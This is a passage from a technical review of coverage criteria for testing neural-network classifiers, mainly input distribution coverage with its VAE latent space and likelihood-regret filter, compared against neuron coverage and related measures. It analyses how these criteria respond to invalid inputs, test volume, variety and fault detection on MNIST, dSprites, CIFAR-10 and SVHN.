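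In this form a person can do the check by hand. Because the squares vary independently, a combination is feasible whenever the smallest possible sum is no greater than the outer radius squared and the largest possible sum is no less than the inner radius squared. Take five dimensions, ten intervals and t = 3:

- If all three fixed coordinates lie in outermost intervals, each is at least 1.28 from zero. Their squares add up to at least 4.9, well below the limit of 5.22², or 27.3.
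- If all three lie in intervals next to zero, the two free coordinates can still make the vector as long as necessary, so it can easily reach the inner radius of 0.25.

These are the extreme cases, so all 1,000 combinations are feasible, and the total is 10,000. Dola and colleagues use the same number in their dSprites experiment.

The same argument covers the other experiments by Dola and colleagues, which use 20 intervals, t = 3 and between 4 and 63 informative dimensions. The squares of three coordinates in outermost intervals add up to at least 8.1, while the squared outer radius is at least 25. At least one dimension is always free, so the hole in the middle excludes nothing. The algorithm should therefore return exactly the unconstrained total in every configuration they evaluated.

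The restriction matters only when t is close to k or very large. For example, with ten dimensions, 20 intervals and t = 10, a vector with every coordinate next to zero has a length of at most 0.40, which is less than the inner radius of 0.88, so these combinations are infeasible. With 63 dimensions, the outer radius excludes nothing until t exceeds 40. Since IDC is designed to avoid such large values of t, in practice its plausibility checks reject some tests but leave the total unchanged.

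This also undermines the intended role of the target density. Dola and colleagues suggest a target density of 0.95 for less critical systems and 0.99999 for critical ones, and they expect the higher value to require much more testing. But in the example with five dimensions, lowering it to 0.95 shrinks the shell to between 0.91 and 3.58 and still leaves all 10,000 combinations feasible. The tester must still cover every combination, but about 5% of realistic tests no longer count, so the lower setting makes full coverage slightly harder to reach instead of easier.

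The algorithm also determines feasibility from geometry alone, without using the data, so it can count combinations that no image can reach. One of the VAEs for Fashion-MNIST has 15 informative dimensions, and in one of them no image can reach 9 of the 20 intervals, as Dola and colleagues acknowledge. That dimension is in 91 of the 455 sets of three dimensions, and 45% of the combinations in each of those sets are unreachable. The three-way score therefore cannot exceed about 91%, even if every other combination is reachable. Counting full combinations over the same intervals would lower the limit to 55%, so t-way counting reduces the problem but does not remove it.

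### The dSprites example

Dola and colleagues give an example with a test suite of four dSprites images and four intervals per dimension. They set t = 1, so coverage depends only on whether each interval of each dimension contains a test.

One of the four images is entirely black, and the filter rejects it because its likelihood regret is above 40.3. The encoder turns each of the other three into ten latent means. Five of these belong to noise dimensions and are dropped, and the other five form a vector. All three vectors have lengths between 0.25 and 5.22, so the three images count toward coverage.

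Five dimensions with four intervals each give 20 one-way values, all of them feasible. Three tests could cover at most 15 of these, but some tests share intervals, so together they cover 11. IDC is therefore 11/20, or 55%. Without the filter, the black image could have added one new interval in each dimension and raised the score to as much as 80%, even though it shows no shape.

A tester can cover the nine missing intervals by choosing one in each dimension, picking a random point inside it, adding random values for the noise dimensions, and running the decoder on the resulting vector. Dola and colleagues needed only two such vectors, which the decoder turned into two new images of shapes that brought the suite to 100% coverage. Since two vectors were enough, no dimension can have been missing more than two of its four intervals, so the three original tests must have covered three intervals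 in one dimension and two in each of the other four.

An ordinary IDC calculation would give the new images that credit only if they also passed the filter and the encoder mapped each one back to the intervals it came from. If the VAE reconstructs its inputs poorly, the encoder may not do this. Extending the method from two images to whole test suites raises further problems.

Full one-way coverage is also a weak standard. The five accepted images contain every interval of every dimension, but they can cover at most 50 of the 160 two-way combinations (31%) and at most 50 of the 640 three-way combinations (8%).

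### What the tester has to choose

The definition of IDC leaves six choices open. The table compares those made in the dSprites example with those made in Dola and colleagues' main experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Choice | dSprites example | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution filter | Likelihood regret, cut-off 40.3 | Mostly likelihood regret; none for standard test images |
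| Encoder | VAE with 5 informative dimensions | Twelve VAEs with 4 to 63 informative dimensions |
| Coverage measure | Total t-way coverage | Total t-way coverage |
| Target density | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Partition | 4 intervals of equal probability | 20 intervals of equal probability |
| t | 1 | 3 |

Dola and colleagues chose settings for the main experiments that would keep the score from levelling off too soon. Two-way coverage stopped rising relatively early in preliminary trials, so they switched to three-way coverage. They then tried between 5 and 25 intervals and chose 20, because no standard test set scored above 80% at that setting with any VAE they used. This left room for further tests to raise the score.

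That is a sensible way to design an experiment, but it doesn't tell a tester how much coverage is enough for a particular product. Dola and colleagues leave the tuning of these settings to future work. Several of the six choices also involve smaller ones. For the encoder, a tester must choose the size of the latent space, the training method and the divergence below which a dimension counts as noise. For the filter, they must choose which images will represent out-of-distribution inputs.

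## Which coverage criteria reward invalid inputs?

Testers of conventional software use invalid inputs on purpose, to exercise the code that checks inputs and handles errors. Most neural networks have no separate code for this. A digit classifier runs a handwritten 7 and an image of static through the same neurons and outputs a digit for both, so any neurons that the static activates count towards the same coverage score.

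Dola, Dwyer and Soffa measured this effect in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), two years before they published IDC. They generated tests with three existing tools, used a VAE to sort the tests into valid and invalid, and compared the coverage of the two groups.

### How many generated tests are invalid?

All three tools search for tests that increase neuron coverage:

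- DeepXplore, the tool of Pei and colleagues, changes an image step by step until similar networks disagree about it. The user limits it to one kind of change: altering the lighting, covering part of the image (occlusion) or blacking out parts of it (blackout).
- DLFuzz works in a similar way but needs only one network, and it keeps each new image close to the original.
- DeepConcolic alternates between running the network and solving constraints to find an input that would activate more neurons.

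Dola and colleagues ran these tools on eight classifiers, four for MNIST and four for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 test images per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single image with a 12-hour limit.

The validity check labeled a test invalid if its reconstruction probability was below a threshold. Reconstruction probability is the probability that the VAE's decoder assigns to the original test after the encoder has compressed it.

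To set the thresholds, Dola and colleagues needed images that were certainly invalid. They used clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST for the MNIST classifiers, and animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 for the SVHN classifiers. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F-scores, 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. At these thresholds, the check wrongly rejected 0.3% of MNIST images and 2.4% of SVHN images, and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothing pictures and 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 images.

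On average, the check labelled 42% of the generated tests invalid, but the share varied widely. It was 100% for DeepConcolic on every classifier. For DeepXplore on MNIST, it was over 90% with occlusion and under 1% with blackout. For DLFuzz, it was between 36% and 46% on three MNIST classifiers, under 1% on the fourth, and between 9% and 20% on SVHN.

Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts an image pixel by pixel and calculates its probability directly. They set its threshold the same way and got almost the same F-scores, 0.99 and 0.92. PixelCNN++ also rejected everything from DeepConcolic and accepted all the MNIST blackout images. However, it rejected every DLFuzz image for MNIST and more than 60% of those for SVHN.

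For the fourth MNIST classifier, the two detectors gave opposite results on nearly every DLFuzz image, although both could tell digits from clothing almost perfectly. DLFuzz keeps its images close to the originals, so a person could probably still read many of the ones that PixelCNN++ classified as invalid. The 42% figure therefore rests on one detector, and the coverage results below depend on the same one.

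### Coverage of valid and invalid tests

The table gives the coverage of valid and invalid tests for one classifier per dataset, LeNet-5 for MNIST and VGG19 for SVHN. Each cell lists the percentage for valid tests first, then for invalid tests.

| Classifier and tool | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Neuron boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, DeepXplore | 70.9 / 79.1 | 12.5 / 59.2 | 0.2 / 3.4 | 0.4 / 6.7 |
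| LeNet-5, DLFuzz | 78.0 / 76.9 | 45.8 / 41.6 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 |
| VGG19, DeepXplore | 74.2 / 74.0 | 24.7 / 40.4 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 1.8 / 5.5 |
| VGG19, DLFuzz | 75.9 / 73.3 | 41.4 / 29.5 | 1.7 / 1.0 | 2.7 / 1.8 |

Dola and colleagues report that invalid tests matched or beat valid ones in 72% of all comparisons. That figure includes DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests at all, so its invalid tests could not lose. Without DeepConcolic, 64 comparisons remain, and they are much closer:

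| Criterion | Invalid tests higher | Valid tests higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| All four | 29 | 26 | 9 |

The number of tests in each group probably explains much of this. Most DLFuzz tests were valid, and the valid tests had higher k-multisection coverage on all eight classifiers. The gap was widest on the fourth MNIST classifier, where fewer than 1% of the tests were invalid. The valid tests there reached 47.5% coverage and the invalid ones 1.6%. With DeepXplore, the invalid tests had higher k-multisection coverage on all eight classifiers. Adding them to the valid tests raised the score by 39 to 55 percentage points on MNIST and by 15 to 17 points on SVHN. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the number of tests,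 and adding any other images would also have raised the score somewhat.

On SVHN, neuron coverage for valid and invalid tests never differed by more than 2.6 points, and adding the invalid tests to the valid ones raised it by at most 0.6 points. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage therefore depend little on whether tests are valid.

A coverage score that doesn't measure realism still causes problems when a tool searches for higher coverage, because the score doesn't guide the search towards realistic images. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, likewise found that higher neuron coverage was associated with less natural generated inputs.

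### Six extra neurons in LeNet-1

One example in the 2021 study does use groups of equal size. Dola and colleagues took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images that each of two tools generated for LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons.

| Tests | Neurons covered, DLFuzz | Neurons covered, DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|
| 100 valid | 24 (0.462) | 36 (0.692) |
| 100 invalid | 23 (0.442) | 35 (0.673) |
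| All 200 | 24 (0.462) | 42 (0.808) |

The valid DeepXplore images cover one neuron more than the invalid ones, so a tester who used neuron coverage to choose between the two suites would pick the valid suite. Both suites cover the same 29 neurons, but the valid images also cover 7 that the invalid ones miss, and the invalid images cover 6 that the valid ones miss. Adding the invalid images to the valid suite therefore raises neuron coverage from 36/52 to 42/52, or from 0.692 to 0.808, even though they don't test how well LeNet-1 reads digits.

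The invalid DLFuzz images add no coverage, because the valid ones already cover the same neurons. The example also lacks a control, and another 100 valid DeepXplore images might have covered some of the six extra neurons too.

The DeepXplore figures don't match the study's main results either, where all the valid DeepXplore tests for LeNet-1 together cover only 38.5% of its neurons (20 of 52). Adding tests cannot lower neuron coverage, so the two results must come from different settings. The example shows that invalid tests can inflate the score, but it doesn't show how much they usually inflate it.

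### Activations outside the training range

Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage should be more likely to reward invalid inputs, because they count only outputs outside a neuron's range on the training data. Realistic images rarely cause such outputs.

Suppose N training images set a neuron's range, and a tester adds n new images from the same distribution. If there are no ties, each of the N + n images is equally likely to produce the neuron's highest output. The chance that one of the new images does so, and therefore covers the neuron's upper corner region, is

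n / (N + n).

For MNIST's 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, the score expected by chance alone is 14.3%. Ma and colleagues measured about that, 13.5%, for the same images on LeNet-4. To reach an expected 90%, a tester would need 540,000 new realistic images. Using unrealistic images is a much easier way to raise the score, because a single one can push many neurons outside their training range.

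The MNIST results fit this explanation. Excluding DeepConcolic, the two boundary criteria give 16 comparisons. The invalid tests scored higher in nine, the valid tests scored higher in two, and both groups scored zero in the other five. Valid tests never scored above 0.5% on either criterion, while invalid DeepXplore tests scored as high as 6.8%.

On SVHN, the invalid tests scored higher in eight of the 16 comparisons and the valid tests in the other eight, but the groups again differed in size. At most a fifth of the DLFuzz tests were invalid, yet they scored higher than the valid tests on two of the four classifiers. On one of these, strong activation coverage was 2.4% for the invalid tests and 0.8% for the valid ones. On the other two classifiers, the valid tests scored between 1.5 and about 5 times as high as the invalid ones, which could be because there were more of them. The SVHN results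 are compatible with a bias towards invalid tests, but confirming it would require comparing groups of equal size.

### Changing the search or changing the score

In 2021, Dola and colleagues responded by changing how DeepXplore searches for tests. They added the reconstruction probability to its goal, so that the search maximises

DeepXplore's original score + λ · reconstruction probability,

where λ sets the weight of validity. The modified tool also discards any image below the validity threshold. Starting from 200 images per dataset, it produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Neuron coverage was at least as high as that of the original tool's valid tests.

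However, the study used the same VAE to guide the search and to evaluate the results. A search that maximises a VAE's score may find images that this VAE scores too highly, and the study didn't check the new images with PixelCNN++ or human reviewers.

IDC instead changes the score, giving no credit to tests that its filter rejects. If the filter were perfect, adding invalid tests to a suite would not change its IDC score.

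Once an invalid test passes the filter, IDC treats it like any other. With three-way combinations and 20 intervals per dimension, each accepted test can cover at most 1/8,000 of the total. A hundred accepted images could therefore add at most 1.25 percentage points, compared with the 11.5 points that 100 invalid images added to LeNet-1's neuron coverage. But the same limit applies to valid tests, so it doesn't favour them. The check on the length of the latent vector helps little because it accepts a wide range of lengths.

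Manifold combination coverage has no such filter. In 2021, Byun and colleagues interpreted their results as showing that it, like neuron boundary coverage, favours inputs unlike the training data.

### The missing comparison

None of the three main studies discussed here ran the obvious experiment, which is to give every criterion the same unfiltered mixture of valid and invalid images and record how much each score rises. The 2021 study of generated tests measured only white-box criteria. When Dola and colleagues later compared IDC with white-box criteria on generated tests, they first removed the out-of-distribution inputs.

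Byun and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They used manifold combination coverage and several white-box criteria to select up to 10,000 tests each from the same pool, in the same random order. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the pools included deliberately corrupted images. But they regard corruption as part of real-world input, so they did not label any image invalid or report how many corrupted images each criterion selected.

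Input distribution coverage (IDC) appears to reward invalid inputs less than neuron coverage does, but the evidence comes from its definition and separate tests of its filter, not from a direct comparison. A comparison that included IDC with the filter switched off would also show how much of the benefit comes from the filter and how much from the latent space. Experiments in this field are generally hard to compare because evaluation methods vary so much, which led Guo and colleagues to call for standard benchmarks in their 2025 survey.

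### How well likelihood regret works

Rejecting images to which the VAE assigns a low likelihood can still let invalid inputs through. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN's images of house numbers. The VAE assigned higher likelihoods to the SVHN images than to CIFAR-10's own test images, and even higher likelihoods to plain images of a single colour.

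Likelihood regret uses the possible improvement in this estimate instead. For an image x, it is

LR(x) = L(x; θ, τ̂) − L(x; θ, τ).

Here L is the VAE's estimate of the log-probability of x, and θ is the trained decoder, which stays fixed. τ is the mean and standard deviation that the trained encoder assigns to x, and τ̂ is the pair that maximizes L for x alone.

Suppose a realistic image's log-probability rises from −100 to −95, while a house number's rises from −80 to −50. The house number has the higher log-probability at first, but its regret is 30 and the realistic image's is 5, so a cut-off between those values would reject the house number and accept the realistic image.

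The score works only if the decoder stays fixed. When Xiao and colleagues let the decoder adapt as well, the VAE could fit almost any single image, and the score no longer separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that a random outside image gets a higher score than a random image from the distribution. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. (For likelihood, a low value counts as a high score.)

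| VAE trained on | Outside images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.201 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA, photographs of celebrities | 0.465 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, photographs of scenes | 0.494 | 0.691 |

Likelihood regret detects crude outliers nearly perfectly but is much weaker on photographs that share CIFAR-10's textures. A random celebrity photograph gets a higher regret than a random CIFAR-10 image only 71% of the time. No other detector that Xiao and colleagues tried did better on the two photographic datasets.

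These results matter for IDC's calibration. Dola and colleagues chose the cut-off for its CIFAR-10 filter using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CelebA, noise and single-colour images. Most of these are crude outliers, unlike the shifted, blurred or partly covered photographs that the filter has to classify. The best cut-off also depends on the mix of outliers. Replacing the CelebA images with more MNIST digits would probably improve the F-score and move the cut-off, without making the filter any better at classifying altered photographs.

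### Three detectors, one set of images

Dola and colleagues also compared likelihood regret with two alternatives, input complexity and ODIN. Input complexity corrects an image's likelihood for how well the image compresses, since simple images tend to get high likelihoods. ODIN uses a classifier's confidence in its answers. They ran all three detectors on the same 2,000 images, which DeepTest and DeepXplore had generated from CIFAR-10. DeepTest transforms images in ways such as rotating, shifting and blurring them.

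| Detector | Accepted | Rejected | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | 1,686 | 314 | 1.17 |
| Input complexity | 1,845 | 155 | 0.19 |
| ODIN | 1,628 | 372 | 0.09 |

ODIN rejected more than twice as many images as input complexity did, so at least 217 images passed one filter and failed the other. Under IDC's main settings, those images could change the score by up to 2.7 percentage points.

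The detectors may disagree on more images than the difference between their totals, because the totals do not show which images each detector rejected. The totals for likelihood regret and ODIN differ by only 58, but the two detectors would disagree on 686 images if they rejected none of the same ones.

Nobody labelled the 2,000 images as valid or invalid, so the experiment cannot show which detector was right. Dola and colleagues favour likelihood regret and write that Xiao and colleagues found it generally more accurate than ODIN. But Xiao and colleagues' main comparison covers only detectors that use generative models, which excludes ODIN. Dola and colleagues sensibly advise testers to compare detectors on their own data before choosing one.

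### Accepting too much or too little

Suppose a tool generates 10,000 tests, 42% of them invalid, and a filter has the error rates that the VAE check had on SVHN. The filter would accept about 260 of the 4,200 invalid tests and reject about 139 of the 5,800 valid ones. Those 260 invalid tests could raise three-way IDC by up to 3.25 points. The real error rates would probably be higher, since the VAE check's rates come from telling house numbers apart from animals and vehicles.

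Wrongly rejecting valid tests may matter more for safety than wrongly accepting invalid ones. A detector rejects images that differ from the training data, so the valid images it rejects are likely to be unusual, such as a digit in a rare handwriting style. A network is also more likely to fail on such images because its training data contained few like them.

If a rejected image is the only one with some combination of latent intervals, that combination stays uncovered and the tester may notice the gap. If ordinary images already cover all its combinations, the score does not change, so the tester cannot tell from it that the suite has lost a rare case. Testers can reduce such losses by setting rejected images aside and inspecting a sample, since IDC only requires that these images not count toward coverage.

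Moving the cut-off to reject more invalid inputs also rejects more valid ones. Choosing it by F-score balances the two errors on the calibration images, but the right balance depends on the system. For a medical classifier, a tester may prefer to accept some invalid images rather than reject valid images of a rare disease.

In 2021, Dola and colleagues suggested a design that would make the filter less arbitrary. The finished system would include an out-of-distribution detector that returns an error for any input it rejects, much like the input check in a conventional program. Testers would test the network only on accepted inputs and test the detector separately on a wider range. If IDC filtered tests with the same detector, any test it wrongly rejected would be an input the network never has to handle in operation. Without the detector in the finished system, the network will still have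 to handle the rare inputs that the filter removed from its tests.

### What filtering costs

Likelihood regret is slow because it retrains the encoder for every test. Dola and colleagues found that filtering 10,000 tests took 8,216 seconds on MNIST, 8,422 on Fashion-MNIST and 10,968 on CIFAR-10. The other steps together took about a minute at most, even with 63 informative dimensions, so filtering accounted for over 99% of IDC's running time.

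Replacing likelihood regret with ODIN cut the slowest of these runs from 11,047 seconds to 893. But ODIN requires a classifier, and therefore labelled data, which IDC otherwise does not need.

At the measured speeds, filtering a million images would take about 13.5 days with likelihood regret and about 25 hours with ODIN. Dola and colleagues used a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, so current hardware should be considerably faster. Xiao and colleagues had already reported less than 0.3 seconds per image for likelihood regret in 2020, or about three and a half days for a million images.

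## Does the latent-space score measure variety or only the number of tests?

Extra tests can never lower IDC or manifold combination coverage (MCC), so a large suite may score well even if its tests are all much alike. In Dola and colleagues' main experiments, every test covers one of the 8,000 combinations in each set of three latent dimensions. If n tests fell on these combinations evenly and at random, the share they covered would average

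1 − (1 − 1/8,000)ⁿ.

This is 12% for 1,000 tests, 46% for 5,000 and 71% for 10,000. IDC also rose with every extra thousand tests, though by less each time, when Dola and colleagues drew random suites of 1,000 to 10,000 real images from standard test sets. All 10,000 MNIST test images together scored 59%. IDC therefore depends on the number of tests, which leaves open how much it also depends on their variety.

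### An experiment with known features

To separate the two effects, Dola and colleagues needed images whose features they knew in advance. They used dSprites, which has 737,280 pictures, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. They set aside a tenth of the pictures as test images and started with a suite that contained only some values of one feature, such as the two smallest scales. Then they enlarged it in two ways:

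- For variety, they added test images with a value that the suite lacked.
- For volume, they added training images with the values that the suite already had, using at least nine times as many images.

The researchers measured three-way coverage by dividing each of the five informative dimensions into 10 intervals. They trained each of three VAE designs ten times to account for randomness in training.

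With one of these designs, a suite limited to the two smallest scales had a median coverage of 60.64%. Adding about 12,000 images with the third scale raised it to 70.93%. Adding 221,212 images with the two smallest scales instead, about 18 times as many, raised it only to 63.16%.

A simple model shows why the number of images had so little effect. If one latent dimension encodes only scale, two of the six scales take up a third of that dimension and reach four of its ten intervals. Six of the ten possible sets of three dimensions include the scale dimension, so coverage cannot exceed (4 + 6 × 0.4)/10 = 64%, however many images the suite contains. With three scales, the limit is 70%. Both limits are close to the measured scores, although a real VAE doesn't separate features this cleanly.

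The starting dSprites suite was already near its coverage limit. It had about 24,600 images, or about 25 for each of the 1,000 combinations in a set of three dimensions. The main experiments have only 1.25 images per combination, with 10,000 images and 8,000 combinations per set. At that density, many reachable combinations are still empty, and more images of the same kind can fill them. The dSprites result shows that variety matters more than volume once a suite is large relative to its grid, but the suites in the main experiments are far from that size.

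Across all features, variety raised coverage more than volume did in 585 of 750 comparisons, or 78%. The difference was statistically significant for shape, scale and both positions, with p-values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³⁰. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 750 comparisons come from only 30 trained VAEs, all tested on the same pictures.

### Why orientation failed

The p-value was 0.99. The test appears to have been one-sided, and if so, a value this high means that adding tests tended to raise coverage more than adding variety did.

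Dola and colleagues attribute this to symmetry. The dataset labels orientation in 40 steps of 9 degrees, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. Squares have only 10 distinct orientations and ellipses 20, while hearts have all 40. Of the 120 labelled pairs of shape and orientation, only 70 look different. A suite with the first 20 orientations contains every distinct orientation of the square and the ellipse, so two-thirds of the images with the other 20 orientations are repeats.

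If this explanation is right, the failure counts in IDC's favor, since the score reflected differences in the images rather than in their labels. But the VAE may instead encode orientation poorly, because orientation is circular and a latent dimension is a straight line. Repeating the experiment with hearts alone would help to separate the two explanations, because hearts have no rotational symmetry.

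Dola and colleagues conclude that IDC measures interactions between features, but their experiment doesn't establish this because each step widened the range of a single feature. A test of interactions would start with a suite that contains every shape and every scale but no small hearts, then add small hearts and check whether coverage rises.

### Noisy copies of 100 images

Yuan and colleagues (2021) had already asked a similar question about white-box criteria in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They took 100 images from CIFAR-10's test set and made thousands of copies with slight random noise. They argued that a good criterion should score the 10,000 real test images above any number of these copies. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage the training data had already reached on ResNet50, one of their networks.

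| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (points) | 2.15 | 2.52 | 4.54 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 (points) | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (points) | 0 | 1.75 | 4.85 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage (intervals) | 146 | 307 | 426 |
| Top-10 neuron patterns (patterns) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

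The 100,000 copies scored highest on every criterion in the table. Yuan and colleagues concluded that most white-box criteria respond to quantity rather than diversity. That fits neuron coverage, which rose mainly when the number of copies grew, but it fits k-multisection coverage less well. Replacing real images with noisy copies while keeping the total at 10,000 added 18.4 points, whereas multiplying the copies by ten added only 1.4, so most of the increase must come from the noise.

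The experiment predates IDC, and Dola and colleagues did not repeat it. A noisy copy would raise IDC only if the noise moved the copy into a different interval, so IDC should do well if the encoder ignores slight noise.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reject the assumption behind the experiment. They argue that whether one suite is more diverse than another depends on the measure, and that noisy copies that look alike to a person may produce very different activity inside the network. By one measure that groups images into clusters, they needed only 40 images to represent the diversity of CIFAR-10's whole test set. They also argue that coverage differs from diversity, because a varied suite of unusual cases can leave most ordinary cases untested.

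Kim and colleagues recommend building a series of test suites, each containing the one before it, and measuring how strongly a criterion responds to each addition, rather than ranking unrelated suites. The dSprites experiment largely does this, because both enlarged suites contain the starting suite. Its assumption that a new feature value adds more variety than repeated values is also better founded, although the orientation result shows that even known features can be misleading.

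Neuron coverage sometimes reflects variety. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several neuron coverage criteria on language models such as BERT and GPT-2. The criteria tracked the diversity of the test distribution in 26 of 33 configurations, and the diversity of categories in 30. The study did not include a latent-space criterion, so it cannot show whether one would do better on text.

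### Is a larger increase better?

Dola and colleagues also compared IDC with six white-box criteria on automatically generated tests. For each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started with the full test set and added 1,000 images at a time from nine sources: DeepXplore, seven DeepTest transformations and DLFuzz. The out-of-distribution filter removed nearly all the brightness-adjusted images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which left 25 of the 27 combinations of dataset and source.

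They reasoned that a good criterion should rise noticeably when a suite gains new kinds of tests, and they counted a rise of at least 1% as noticeable. IDC rose by less than that in 5 of the 25 cases, compared with 19 for strong neuron activation coverage and 8 for distance-based surprise coverage. They used the VAEs that gave IDC its smallest increases, which put IDC at a disadvantage in this comparison.

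IDC's increases were significantly larger than those of neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage and likelihood-based surprise coverage, but not significantly larger than those of strong activation coverage (p = 0.07) or distance-based surprise coverage (p = 0.55). On CIFAR-10, distance-based surprise coverage rose more than IDC for seven of the nine sources.

The 1% threshold also means different things for different criteria. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons, so activating one more neuron raises neuron coverage by 1.9 points, and any increase is well above the threshold. Pei and colleagues found that a rise of only one or two points in neuron coverage could accompany a large gain in diversity. For IDC, the size of an increase depends on the partition, which Dola and colleagues had chosen to leave room for increases.

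A large increase does not by itself make a criterion good, since a criterion that simply counted tests would rise every time. The top-10 neuron pattern criterion in Yuan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. It counts the distinct patterns formed by the ten most active neurons in each layer, and every one of the 100,000 noisy copies produced a new pattern. The criterion would look excellent by the 1% standard, although it does not measure whether the images differ in any way that matters.

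The experiment needed a control that added 1,000 more ordinary images to the suite. If images were spread evenly across the combinations, this would raise IDC from 71.3% to 74.7%, an increase of 3.4 points without any new kind of test. Real images are less evenly spread, so the actual increase may differ, but without measuring it, nobody can tell how much of IDC's increase came from the novelty of the generated tests.

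### One-sided test sets

Dola and colleagues next compared IDC with mutation testing, which makes altered copies of a network, called mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite distinguishes from the original. The researchers used DeepCrime, which creates mutants by imitating mistakes developers make when training networks.

They split MNIST's test images into digits that lean left and digits that lean right, and Fashion-MNIST's into clothing and a second group of footwear and bags. The table gives both scores as percentages.

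| Test set | Mutation score | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, leaning left | 100 | 36.34 |
| MNIST, leaning right | 93.33 | 32.81 |
| MNIST, all | 100 | 59.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, footwear and bags | 91.93 | 25.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 80.64 | 36.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, all | 100 | 56.95 |

On MNIST, the one-sided sets scored on average 3.3% lower than the full test set on mutation score and 41.7% lower on IDC. On Fashion-MNIST, they scored 13.7% and 45.7% lower. A tester who relied on the mutation score could conclude that left-leaning digits alone were an adequate test set.

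But the one-sided sets are also smaller than the full set, and Dola and colleagues did not measure random subsets of the same size. Fashion-MNIST has 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, so the footwear and bags make up 4,000 images and the clothing 6,000. If images were spread evenly over the combinations, random subsets of 4,000 and 6,000 images would lose 45% and 26% of the full set's coverage, while the one-sided sets lost 56% and 36%. By this estimate, about 10 percentage points of each loss come from lack of variety and the rest from the smaller number of images.

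The comparison is also somewhat unfair to mutation testing, which is meant to reveal faults. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that DeepCrime's mutants were not designed to detect gaps in variety. They suggest training a new kind of mutant on data that lacks certain combinations of latent features, so that only a test suite containing those combinations could expose the mutant.

### Does manifold combination coverage produce balanced suites?

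Byun and colleagues controlled for number more carefully when they evaluated MCC, because every criterion selected tests from the same pool with the same limit. They measured the semantic balance of the resulting suites, which is how closely the mix of tests matches the training data:

balance(T) = 1 − JSD(P_T ‖ P_train).

P_T and P_train are the distributions of some feature in the test suite and in the training data. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A suite that covers only five of ten equally common classes, in equal proportions, still has a balance of about 0.69.

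The gain was clearest on the Udacity driving images, where the pool came from different driving conditions than the training data. The table shows the balance for the three steering networks.

| Selection method | LeNet | Network-in-Network | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.641 |
| MCC, 5 bins per dimension | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| MCC, 6 bins per dimension | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.766 |
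| Best white-box criterion | 0.686 | 0.724 | 0.761 |

The gain probably comes from using the training data to set the bins, since a test suite spread evenly over those bins resembles the training data along each latent dimension. A random sample keeps any imbalance in the pool it is drawn from.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, MCC mostly matched random selection or did slightly worse. Random suites already had a balance of 0.976 to 0.990 because the pools contained equal numbers of each class. MCC helped more when Byun and colleagues first selected the images the network was least certain about, which tends to favour difficult classes. With five bins, MCC improved the balance of these suites for seven of the nine networks. On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, however, distance-based surprise coverage produced better-balanced suites than MCC.

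Byun and colleagues measured balance only by label, using the class for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ranges of steering angle for Udacity. Their datasets recorded no other features, so the results don't show whether MCC also balances handwriting styles, lighting or weather. A suite with 1,000 nearly identical images of each digit would have almost perfect label balance, yet its MCC score would be close to zero.

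## Do suites with higher coverage find more faults?

A varied test suite is better than a repetitive one only if it exposes more faults in the network. Since 2019, researchers have looked for a link between coverage and failures, first for neuron coverage and later for the latent-space criteria. The correlations they report range from near zero to nearly perfect. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they compared suites of the same size.

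### Neuron coverage

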